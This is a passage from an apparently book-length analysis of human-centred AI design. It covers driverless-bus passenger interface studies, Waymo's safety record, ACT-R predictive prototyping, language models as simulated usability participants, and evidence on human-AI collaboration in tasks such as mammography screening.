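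| During | Explains an unexpected stop | A reason, such as a passenger boarding or a pedestrian in the road |
| During | Lets someone off early | A way to end the ride and book a connection |
| During | Helps in an emergency | A button that reaches a person who can act |
| After | Checks that everyone has got off | A reminder, and staff to deal with anyone who stays |
| After | Gives directions | A map to the final destination |

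A pick-up point with no sign or shelter is hard to find. *How Can I Find My Ride?* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, is about helping passengers find these "virtual stops".

A passenger who wants to get off a shared bus early cannot just name a new destination, as in a taxi, because the detour would delay everyone else. The project's app therefore let passengers leave at the next possible stop and book a connecting ride. One person who tried it said it would be "embarrassing" if everyone on board knew who had asked for an extra stop. The designers focused on phone apps partly because a phone can give each passenger information privately.

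Safety also conflicts with privacy when passengers share a ride with strangers. In his doctoral dissertation, *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ergosign designer Lukas Flohr (2023) reports that passengers need more information about their fellow travellers at night, and that participants preferred to share rides with women. If an app gave a woman travelling at night information about the passengers already on board, it would presumably also give them information about her.

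### A bus ride in an office

For a study first published in 2020, Flohr's team had no driverless bus to test, so they simulated one. They fixed three cheap action cameras to the windscreen and side windows of a car and drove it through city traffic. They then projected the footage around a group of seats in an ordinary office, filling about 270 degrees of the view. A display showed the route, the next stops and any delays. The simulator needed no wheel or pedals because passengers do not steer, and building it took no programming.

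Nine HCI professionals each took a 20-minute ride and said what they were thinking. They suggested adding the sounds of doors and other passengers. The team added these sounds, then recruited 31 people for two 14-minute rides each. On both rides, another passenger got on at the first stop and left at the second. On one ride, participants only heard this passenger and saw a notice on the display, while on the other, an actor walked in and joined them.

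Participants rated the realism of the ride at 4.23 out of 5 with the actor and 3.81 without. One said it was "kind of spooky when the guy came in". However, scores on a standard questionnaire about feeling present in a simulated place did not differ significantly. Symptoms of motion sickness were low on both rides but slightly worse with the actor, at 19.7 against 17.3 on a scale from 11 to 100. Flohr concluded that an actor was not generally worth the effort, but could be useful for studying situations that depend on other people. He suggests that the symptoms may partly reflect the ordinary stress of having a stranger nearby. If so, the actor revealed a stress of riding shared buses that a recording of footsteps could not.

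A filmed ride is the same for everyone, so differences in participants' reactions cannot come from the traffic or the weather. It also lets designers find confusing messages cheaply, before anyone has built a vehicle. But the seats do not move, and three participants said they felt an urge to move with the picture. The film also cannot respond to passengers, so if one asks to get off, the bus can stop only where the designers recorded a stop. Most importantly, nobody in an office is at risk from traffic, so a high comfort rating there is poor evidence that people would feel safe on the road.

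### A chatbot or an app with buttons

Flohr and colleagues rebuilt the simulator with large television screens and used it to compare two phone apps: one with a map and buttons, and a chatbot called AVA (Autonomous Vehicle Assistant).

Before AVA was designed, 70 people answered a survey about what it should be like. Respondents preferred the operator's logo to a human or robotic face. Most also wanted the chatbot to write "your shuttle will be there in 5 minutes" rather than "I'll be there in 5 minutes". These preferences support Shneiderman's objection to machines that pose as people, although respondents had not yet used either version.

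Six experts then tested the button app and five tested the chatbot. The chatbot scored lowest on dependability, with 1.1 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.8 for the button app. The researchers took this score as a sign that the chatbot was hard to predict and gave people too little sense of control. Five of the six experts who tested the button app found some unfamiliar functions unclear, such as ending a trip early.

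After improving both apps, the researchers tested them with 34 people, 17 for each app. Participants imagined travelling to a park with a friend and then going home. They booked a ride, followed directions to the bus, scanned a ticket at a paper model of the door panel, took the simulated ride and rated the service. One journey went to plan. On the other, they had to change the departure time before leaving and change the destination to a restaurant halfway through the ride.

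Both apps scored well, but participants found the service more satisfying and attractive with the button app. Their intention to use the service was higher with buttons when the journey went to plan and higher with the chatbot when plans changed, and this effect was large. The researchers had predicted this pattern for intention to use, but also for usefulness, satisfaction and three measures of how well the app worked. It appeared in none of these other measures, so they rejected their hypotheses.

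One positive result out of six is weak support for using a chatbot when plans change. The prototypes also had different faults. AVA failed to understand some requests and left people with no way to continue, while the button app highlighted the parts of the screen that worked whenever someone tapped in the wrong place. Chatbots built on current language models would misunderstand far fewer requests, so the study is little evidence of how one would compare with a button app today.

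Flohr and colleagues recommend an app with buttons, supplemented by text conversation when people need an explanation or help with a mistake. Shneiderman proposed a similar combination of ordinary language and control panels for chatbots in 2026.

The participants' complaints may be more useful to a bus designer than the comparison. During the ride, 15 of the 34 felt they did not have enough information. Seven of them meant the change of plan, when the display in the bus did not show what they needed. A team that tested only the phone app would have missed this. Participants also wondered what would happen if someone refused to get off, boarded without a ticket or had an emergency. Those situations require staff, whether the interface uses buttons or chat.

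### A hidden driver on real roads

The next step towards realism was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person does what participants believe the machine is doing. Flohr's team rented an electric minivan and hung a black curtain between the front and back seats. Participants sat in the back and watched the view from a windscreen camera on a 43-inch television. The researchers told them that the van drove itself and that the person in front was a safety driver required by law, but that person did all the driving. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

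Thirty people aged 20 to 70 rode through city traffic for about 10 minutes with each of three displays. The simplest showed the road and the message "System: OK". The second added a count of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic signs that the software had detected. The third also drew coloured boxes around them.

Compared with the simplest display, the boxes raised participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was from 3.1 to 4.0 out of 5. Ratings of usefulness rose from −0.4 to 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2. Trust in the automation and the feeling of safety did not differ significantly between the displays. Half the participants liked the boxes best, but a third ranked them last. Passengers apparently differ in how much they want to see, so a bus should let them choose.

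The higher ratings for understanding should be treated with caution, because the boxes had nothing to do with how the van drove. Software detected objects through a single camera, while a person drove by looking at the road. The researchers had told participants that the display used a separate camera, but also that the van navigated by detecting objects. Participants therefore felt they understood the van better after watching a display that could not show what the van would do next. Drivers in the Delft steering experiment were similarly mistaken about how well the car understood them.

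The "System: OK" message never changed during the study. This was a reasonable simplification for a test, but on a real bus the message would be dangerous if it stayed on the screen after a sensor failed.

On real roads, participants felt the van brake and turn, so the study could detect effects that a film cannot, such as nausea, which was slightly more common with the boxes than with the count of objects. But the researchers could not control the traffic or weather, so each ride was slightly different. They used one driver throughout and asked for the relaxed style of a professional chauffeur. The study could therefore show how people respond to a display during a smooth ride, but not how they would react if software braked for no visible reason or blocked a junction.

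Only a vehicle that really drives itself can show how passengers respond to having no driver. Flohr notes that the experimental vehicles then available were expensive and often slow, confined to certain areas or accompanied by a safety driver. Passengers who can see a safety driver may trust the vehicle for that reason. Designers can now study passengers in commercial driverless taxis, which is a better option, but a taxi is a limited substitute for a bus full of strangers.

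### Whether passengers control the bus

Flohr describes the people in a driverless vehicle as passive passengers with no control over the driving. A driverless bus could still rate higher on human control than the airbag, which is low on Shneiderman's chart, because Shneiderman rates the lift high even though its passengers do not steer either. The bus's rating depends on which of the passengers' choices affect the journey.

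Choosing the destination gives passengers real control because it sets the bus's goal. For each request, the project's app offered three rides that differed in price, travel time and walking distance. Passengers chose one of these rides, but they did not choose the route or who else was on board.

Being able to stop the ride also gives passengers control, but its value depends on how soon the bus stops. Someone who has decided to go to a restaurant can wait for the next suitable place, but someone sitting next to a passenger who has become threatening may not be able to. A bus therefore needs one command for changing plans and another for getting out as soon as it is safe, and passengers have to be able to tell them apart quickly.

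A remote operator may give passengers some control over the bus or only reassurance. If the operator can see inside the bus, stop it, open the doors and send help, a passenger can influence the bus through the operator, much as she could by calling out to a driver. If the operator can only talk, she has no more control than before. The help button could look the same in both cases, so passengers would have to learn from the bus company what the operator can do.

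The display mostly gives passengers information rather than control. A passenger who sees no box around a cyclist cannot brake. Information can still support control when there is time to act on it, for example when a passenger learns of a long delay and gets off. It is also useful when passengers cannot act on it, because someone who knows that the bus has stopped to collect a passenger does not have to wonder whether it has broken down.

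When a bus has no driver, passengers lose a person on board who can see what is happening, listen to them and stop at once. They never steered the bus themselves, and most of the driver's control passes to the company and its remote staff. As with the hospital pain-relief pumps, a single score for human control does not show who has that control. A driverless bus could have excellent supervision while its passengers have little influence.

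Flohr's main aim was to overcome the obstacles to people accepting driverless vehicles, so his measures include trust, satisfaction, comfort and the intention to use the service. A reassuring interface could score well on all of these without giving passengers more control. The simulator study of the two apps came closest to testing control, because participants had to end a ride early. None of these three studies staged an emergency and timed how long a passenger took to stop the bus or reach someone who could help.

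### Shneiderman's forecast and the driverless taxis of 2026

In February 2020 Shneiderman wrote that self-driving cars had high automation but "inadequate human control". He proposed 2040 as the date by which they could become reliable, safe and trustworthy, with high levels of both automation and human control. He warned that passengers might not be able to read or sleep on the way within a decade. The obstacles he listed included snow, roadworks, vandalism and directions from the police.

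Less than seven years later, driverless taxis were carrying passengers on a large scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, based on the state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These cars have level 4 driving automation, so they work only in certain areas and conditions.

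Waymo publishes its crash record beside an estimate of how average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The figures count every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
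| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but outsiders can check them. Developers have to report such crashes to the US road safety regulator, Waymo provides the data for download, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The method corrects for some parts of a city being more dangerous than others. For injuries of any severity, it adjusts the figure for human drivers upwards because people do not report every crash to the police. It does not adjust the figure for serious injuries, so if anything that comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

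Other features of the comparison favour Waymo. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. This may improve the overall injury figures somewhat, but it cannot explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

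The results also apply only to certain roads. The human benchmark excludes motorways, and the five cities in the comparison have little snow, one of the obstacles on Shneiderman's list. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A detailed map makes a street a little more like Shneiderman's standardised lift shaft, but cyclists can still enter the street.

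Within these limits, Shneiderman's timetable was too slow, and the safety gains did not depend on giving passengers more control over the driving. Passengers' lack of responsibility may even help, because a driverless taxi does not rely on them to supervise the automation. The driver in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 was supposed to do so and did not.

Shneiderman could answer that his forecast never required passengers to drive. The regional centres he imagined would supervise the cars, track near misses and adjust speeds to suit the weather. Waymo relies on some remote staff. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that the company will need teleoperators, who assist the cars from a distance, as well as vehicles when it expands its fleet from about 4,000.

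The crash rates describe the cars and these staff working together, so they cannot show how much of the safety comes from human supervision. Estimating that share would require data on how often the cars send requests for help, what the staff can make them do and how many cars each person supervises. If Waymo expands its fleet fivefold without hiring in proportion, each employee will have more cars to watch. That may work if the cars need help less often, but better driving software will not reduce how often passengers need help because they fall ill or quarrel.

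This matters more on a shared bus than in a taxi, because strangers travel together with no staff on board. Crash statistics do not include problems such as a passenger missing her stop because the display was confusing, or waiting ten minutes for an answer after pressing the help button at midnight.

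## Predicting how people will use an interface with simulated users

Testing the bus interfaces took dozens of participants, a simulator and a rented van. In their third project, Wallach and colleagues simulated the users instead. They built a prototyping tool in which an artificial user works through a task on the screen, so that designers can estimate how long people will take. They call this predictive prototyping and presented it in *Predictive Prototyping for Real-World Applications* (2019), a Designing Interactive Systems conference paper. They have used the tool on interfaces ranging from phone apps to the controls of machines that rivet aircraft parts together.

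An ordinary usability test is a poor way to find out how fast practised users work. Participants have never seen the interface before, so their times include learning it. Researchers often ask them to think aloud, which slows them down, and seldom ask them to hurry. Someone who operates a riveting machine every day will soon be much faster, but few design teams can let participants practise long enough to reach that speed.

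HCI researchers have tried to calculate how long a task will take since at least 1980, when Stuart Card and colleagues introduced the keystroke-level model. It breaks a routine task into keystrokes, mouse movements and pauses for thought, and adds up their durations. The analyst has to decide where people will stop to think. A later program, CogTool, let designers demonstrate a task on a mock-up and wrote the model for them, but its early versions still treated thinking as a pause of estimated length. Wallach's team wanted to calculate the length of those pauses from a theory of memory.

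### From a demonstration to a predicted time

Suppose a designer wants to know how long an operator will take to load a riveting program, switch on the dust extraction and start the machine. She first draws the screens in a design program called Antetype and links them, as she would for any interactive prototype. She also marks which objects on the screen the simulated user can perceive.

Next she demonstrates the task. She clicks "Load", picks the program, ticks a box for the dust extraction and clicks "Start", while the tool records each action, its place in the sequence and the label of the button. The recording cannot capture her reasons, so she adds an instruction to tick the box only when it is empty, because the operator should leave it alone if the dust extraction is already on.

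The tool turns the recording and the instructions into a model of a person who can do the task. The designer chooses how many times the model performs the task, and can either watch it work, with coloured circles marking its attention and gaze, or skip to the results. These include the time for the whole task and for its parts, and a curve showing how performance improves with practice.

If one step looks slow, the designer can move or enlarge a button and run the model again, usually without repeating the demonstration, so she can compare several layouts in an afternoon, before anyone has programmed the real interface.

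### How ACT-R produces the times

The generated model runs in ACT-R, which is a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a computer model of human memory, perception and action that can simulate a person doing a task. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, describe this architecture as a theory of cognition implemented as a computer program. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed ACT-R to explain human thought in general, so its assumptions about memory do not depend on any one interface.

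ACT-R has two kinds of memory. Declarative memory holds facts, such as "the step after loading the program is the dust extraction". Procedural memory holds if-then rules, such as "if the next step is a button and the button is in view, move the mouse to it". Other parts of ACT-R simulate the eyes and hands. To click "Start", the model has to retrieve this step from memory, find the button, move the mouse and press. Each of these takes time, and a small or distant button takes longer to reach.

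Recall gets faster with practice because each fact has an activation, B, which depends on when the person used it before. Leaving out random noise and the influence of context, the equation is

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here t is the time in seconds since one earlier use, and the sum covers all earlier uses. The exponent d sets how fast memories fade, and is usually 0.5. A use 100 seconds ago then adds 0.10 to the sum and a use 10 seconds ago adds 0.32. The time needed to retrieve the fact is

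T = F·e^−B

where F is a constant that converts activation into seconds.

If an operator last used a fact 10 seconds and 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.416, B is −0.88 and retrieval takes 2.40F. If the operator also used it 1 second ago, the sum rises to 1.416, B rises to 0.35 and retrieval takes 0.71F. The logarithm and the exponential cancel out, so the retrieval time is F divided by the sum.

The same equation yields a learning curve. If an operator repeats the task once a minute and needs a certain fact once each time, retrieving it takes 7.7F on the second run, when she has used it once before. It takes 4.5F on the third run, 1.38F on the thirteenth and 1.32F on the fourteenth. Practice speeds up retrieval a great deal at first and then hardly at all, as people who learn a new program usually find.

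ACT-R can predict how long people will take with a new interface because constants such as the memory decay rate, d, do not depend on the interface. The designer needs to specify only the screens and the steps.

### Predicted and measured times for the riveting machine

The team tested the tool on a new interface for software that controls an aircraft riveting machine. Fifteen people who worked with computers professionally learned the steps of one task, practised it once and then performed it 14 times. A designer demonstrated the same task to the tool, and the model also performed it 14 times.

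The model was clearly slower than the participants, but it improved with practice in almost the same pattern. The two learning curves had an r² of 0.97, where 1 would mean that the average times rose and fell exactly in step. The team left all of ACT-R's settings at their default values. Adjusting them afterwards would have brought the model's times closer to the participants' times, but a designer who needs a forecast has no measurements to guide the adjustment.

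The test was fair, but r² overstates how well the model did. If people took 40, 30 and 25 seconds and a model predicted 80, 60 and 50, r² would be a perfect 1, even though every prediction was twice as long as the real time. A factory manager who needs to know whether operators can finish within 30 seconds could not rely on such a model. Most learning curves also fall steeply and then level off, so a model that predicts this shape will correlate well with them even if its account of memory is wrong.

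Designers mostly want to know which of two layouts is faster. A simulated user that is too slow by the same proportion on every task would still rank them correctly. But if it were too slow only at recalling facts, it would bias the comparison towards layouts that display every option and against layouts that practised users know by heart. A test with one interface cannot reveal this error, so a better test would time people on several designs and check whether the simulated user ranks the designs in the same order.

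The participants were also not riveting operators. They used a prototype at a computer, whereas an operator may have to look back and forth between the screen and an aircraft part.

A recent model for nuclear power stations had to predict a wider range of times. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, wanted to know how long operators need to find and check values on a control-room screen, because an operator who chooses the right action can still act too late. Their model draws on ACT-R and uses measurable features of the screen as input. One is the number of visible elements, since a value is harder to find among 13 than among four. Another is the share of element pairs with confusingly similar names. A screen with ten elements has 45 pairs, so if nine have similar names, the score is 0.2.

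Xiao and colleagues fitted the model to part of their data, with separate settings for students and experienced operators, and tested it on the rest. Its predictions were wrong by 3.17 seconds on average. Their correlation with the measured times was 0.664, so they accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation. The 0.97 from the riveting test is much higher, but it describes how average times changed as people repeated one task, while the nuclear figure also reflects differences between steps and between people. An average error of three seconds matters much more when an operator has ten seconds to act than when she has five minutes.

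### What a timing model leaves out

Both models describe people who do the task correctly. Xiao and colleagues used only successful attempts, and in Antetype the designer demonstrates the correct path to the model. The simulated user therefore never makes a newcomer's mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu. These mistakes usually waste far more time than a badly placed button does. Wallach's team has begun work on predicting errors.

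The model also cannot simulate users who misunderstand what a product is for. If half the users of a phone app think that its "Archive" button deletes their messages, those users will avoid it, even if the model can press it quickly. The model cannot show that nobody wants the app either, because the designer gave the model its goal.

The models also leave out enjoyment. Ritter and colleagues expect future versions of ACT-R to include emotions and physiology, which might help predict when people get tired or frustrated. But the Delft steering experiment suggested that even a perfect prediction of behaviour might not show how people feel about a machine. A timing model therefore cannot be used to determine whether an interface supports self-efficacy, one of Shneiderman's goals.

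Speed can be the wrong goal as well. A confirmation step before the machine drills into a fuselage adds a few seconds to every run and may prevent a very expensive mistake. The tool would report the added time but not the risk of that mistake, so a team that judged designs by predicted time alone would remove the step.

These gaps matter less for a riveting machine than for a phone app, because the machine's operator is trained, follows a fixed procedure, has to use the machine and will repeat the task thousands of times. Someone who has just downloaded an app has no training or fixed procedure and may delete it after a minute.

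### Language models as test participants

Unlike ACT-R, large language models seem able to respond to any screen without a demonstration and to explain their choices in words. Companies such as Aaru and Simile now sell simulations of customers and audiences. Researchers can test whether these simulated users behave like real ones.

The largest recent test used first-click studies, in which participants see a picture of a screen and show where they would click first to complete a task. For *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) obtained 12 such studies, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, that organisations had run for their own purposes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same instructions and pictures, along with a list of places it could click, because the models were bad at giving accurate coordinates.

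The researchers prompted the model to estimate how a whole group of participants would divide their clicks. Separately, they prompted it to play one participant at a time, each with a different age, education and personality.

| | Real participants | Model simulating the group | Model playing one person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different places clicked per task, on average | 9.00 | 5.38 | 1.16 |
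| Spread of clicks (0 = all on one place, 1 = evenly spread) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Tasks in which clicks differed significantly from real ones | – | 53% | 96% |

When the model played individual users, nearly all of them clicked in the same place, so testing a hundred of them would have taught a design team little more than testing one. The model did better when it estimated the clicks of the whole group, and its most popular place matched people's in 71 per cent of tasks. Giving the model a detailed description of the real participants did not make its clicks more accurate. GPT-5.2, a newer model, spread its clicks more widely when it reasoned before answering, but came no closer to the pattern of people's clicks.

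A match of 71 per cent may not be good enough for a quick check, because the model tended to choose a label that resembled the wording of the task, which is often the answer the designer intended. It left out many of the people who misread a label or clicked on a banner that only looked like a link. Designers run these tests to find such people, and a simulation without them will make a confusing page seem to work.

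The model's comments were no more reliable. They included complaints about loading speed, though the page was a still picture. When a task mentioned family plans, they included praise for the page as family-friendly, though nothing on it was aimed at families. Real participants explained what they had expected to find, what they had missed and when they had given up.

Kuric and colleagues work with UXtweak, a platform for user research, so they have an interest in showing that companies still need real participants. They ran each simulation once and tested two models from one company, both now well behind the best. They expect later models to have the same faults because those also learn from text, but only tests of later models can show whether they are right. It is hard to say how much of the 53 per cent is due to the model unless we also know how often two groups of real people differ.

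### A language model with a memory

One possible remedy is to combine the two approaches. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated user from separate modules for noticing, remembering, interpreting, deciding and acting, a structure partly inspired by ACT-R. The modules mostly use a language model, GPT-5.4, where ACT-R would use equations. If the noticing module misses a button, the later modules cannot choose it, just as a person cannot click a button they have overlooked.

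Simulated users let researchers change one thing about the user and watch the effect. In one demonstration, a report was unavailable at first. The simulated user tried again and got the report when its frustration was set low, but decided to ask for help after one try when it was set high. In another, Chi and colleagues altered the screen's colours to imitate a form of colour blindness, and the simulated user opened text labels before choosing an item. Each demonstration compares only two recordings, so it shows that the settings can change the simulated user's behaviour, but not that frustrated or colour-blind people would do the same.

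In a test on 1,208 recorded human actions, COGENT predicted the person's exact next action 59.8 per cent of the time. The same language model, told only to behave like a human user, did so 53.7 per cent of the time. After each prediction, the researchers reset the simulation to the path the person had actually taken, so an early mistake could not cause later ones.

When COGENT worked through 43 Windows tasks by itself, its sequences of actions differed from people's about twice as much, on average, as people's differed from each other's. Its sequences were closer to people's than the simply prompted model's were. But this advantage was no longer significant when that model made five proposals for each step and took a majority vote, which needs about as much computing as COGENT. COGENT still reproduced the overall mix of clicks, typing and other actions better. Its modules therefore seem to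 capture something about how people use a computer, though some of the improvement came from extra computing.

The simulated user's feelings were more realistic than their effects on its behaviour. Chi and colleagues compared its feelings with those reported by 42 people, and found that the relationships between feelings such as effort and frustration ranked in much the same order of strength in both. However, people who felt more pressed for time switched less between mouse and keyboard, and the simulated user did not. A design team could therefore read a plausible account of a stressed user and still misjudge what stressed users do.

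Language models also simulate beginners poorly because they have already learned too much, which is a serious weakness when predicting a newcomer's first encounter with an unfamiliar product. An ACT-R model starts with the general skills and task knowledge that its designers give it. COGENT can start with an empty memory, but its language model has already learned about thousands of programs in training, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this affects how it interprets a screen.

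Language models have done better at reviewing interfaces than at simulating users. In a heuristic evaluation, experts check an interface against general rules, such as whether it gives feedback after each action. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) found that a language model identified 73 and 77 per cent of the usability issues in two apps, while five human experts together found 57 and 63 per cent. A reviewer does not have to reproduce the mistakes and differences of a varied group of people. But the review only lists likely problems, and a team still has to find out which of them trouble its users.

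### Fewer users in human-centred design

Wallach and colleagues say the project combines Shneiderman's two kinds of AI research, because it emulates people to build a useful application. The project fits his advice well. Although ACT-R imitates human memory, the simulated user is clearly not a colleague. The designer works with a drawing program that also reports times, and she decides what to test and what to change.

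Synthetic users based on language models fit Shneiderman's advice less well, because they produce comments that read like a real user's account. In the first-click tests, one simulated participant described a task as "very easy" after scanning to the bottom of a page with all its relevant content at the top. A designer who reads such a remark may imagine a person behind it, so Shneiderman's complaint that humanlike machines deceive people applies here to designers.

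Wallach and colleagues recommend predictive prototyping because it gives designers figures "without the need to conduct effortful user studies", but in the same paper they call field observation indispensable for intensive care. Recommending a method because it needs fewer real users seems somewhat at odds with arguing that people should be at the centre.

The two claims are compatible if simulation replaces only timing tests. The tool's developers regard usability tests with people as irreplaceable, and their method depends on earlier research to identify which tasks matter before a designer can demonstrate them. In the intensive-care project, a model could have estimated how long a nurse needs to enter an observation, but it could not have shown that nurses see patients more often than doctors do, which is the reason to let nurses enter observations. The team can use any time that simulation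 saves to do research on the ward.

A company could also treat the saving as a reason to cancel the field visit. Predicted times arrive almost at once, look precise and cost little, while field research takes weeks and may show that the project was a mistake. Managers under pressure will find the predictions easier to pay for. Speeding up the later stages of design also does not help designers who have no say in what to build.

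Kuric and colleagues suggest a more modest use for language models: trying out a study before real participants take part, for instance by checking whether its questions are clear. This makes it cheaper to involve people, without replacing them. If the model misses a confusing question, the first few participants will reveal the problem.

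## Whether human control improves results

Research with users can make a system easier to control, but someone who controls a system easily may still get worse results than the system would produce alone. Shneiderman claims that well-designed systems with high human control and high automation can increase human performance, even "dramatically". The following example uses invented figures to show what this increase depends on.

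Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time and its user can override any answer. She corrects half of its errors but wrongly reverses 4 per cent of its correct answers. In every 100 cases she corrects 2.5 errors and reverses 3.8 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 93.7 per cent. With a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the same user raises accuracy to 86.8 per cent.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Errors fixed per 100 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 100 cases | Accuracy with the user |
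|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.0 | 3.2 | 86.8% |
| 90% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 91.4% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 93.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% |

If the system's accuracy is p, and the user corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly reverses a share w of its correct answers, accuracy with the user is

p + c(1 − p) − wp

This user improves results only when the system's accuracy is below 92.6 per cent. To improve the system that is 95 per cent accurate, she would have to correct more than 76 per cent of its errors, or wrongly reverse fewer than 2.6 per cent of its correct answers. She can improve results without being more accurate than the system overall, provided she is good at telling when it is wrong.

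### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

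The combination of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like the user in the illustration.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. Participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. They would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Participants who identified birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have answered correctly in at least 17 of every 27 cases that the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at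 judging when to trust the AI.

Comparing people and AI working together with whichever does better alone is a demanding test. A manager does not know beforehand which will do better, and picking the winner afterwards slightly overstates its performance, since part of its lead may be luck. The comparison is still the right one for deciding whether to keep a person in the process at all.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used AI agents to find the studies, extract the figures and pool them. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but the true figure may be lower because smaller experiments reported larger gains. In the 171 results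 that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

The agents may have misread some studies. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers qualified. But the new results closely match those the researchers had reached by hand, so extraction errors are less likely to have produced the pattern.

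People and AI working together had better results in experiments where they handled different parts of a task than in those where both did the whole task. This was true whether their results were compared with those of people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. The finding is only a correlation, since experiments were not assigned to one arrangement or the other, but it fits Shneiderman's example of a camera, which steadies the image while the photographer frames it.

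Giving people access to a system that outperforms them may not improve their results much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites earlier research in which people discounted correct AI advice.

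Shneiderman's claim holds if taken literally, because it is about human performance, and people do perform better with AI than without it. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that people in control of an AI get better results than the AI would alone. They were also not designed to measure how much control people had. A direct test would keep the AI the same and vary how much control people have, as the Delft steering experiment did on a small scale.

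### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

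Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read each scan the AI system scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan it scored 10, about a tenth of the total. Radiologists always saw the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without these marks. They then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, with instructions to recall the riskiest 1 per cent unless the alarm was obviously false. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the better ones could not all choose the same group.

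| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group had no more than 20 per cent more of these cancers. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group.

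These results support Shneiderman's claim that high automation and human control can go together and improve performance. The radiologists gave up some control, because software now determined how much attention each scan received. They still decided whom to recall, but the trial cannot show whether this improved the results, because it had no group in which recall decisions were made by AI alone.

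Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The radiologist therefore seems to have added about 6 per cent to the number of cancers found by AI alone, although the margins of error overlap.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue never cause harm. In the interim analysis of the larger trial, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread in this way, compared with 38 in the control group. The trial did not measure deaths, and all the readings were done at one unit, mostly by experienced radiologists. However, results from routine screening in Germany are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*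 cites a study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls.

### What radiologists overrule

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when people overrule an AI system that reads scans. In NHS breast screening, two people read each scan, and others settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. The researchers took the past scans of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of readers then arbitrated. More than three years of follow-up showed which women had developed cancer.

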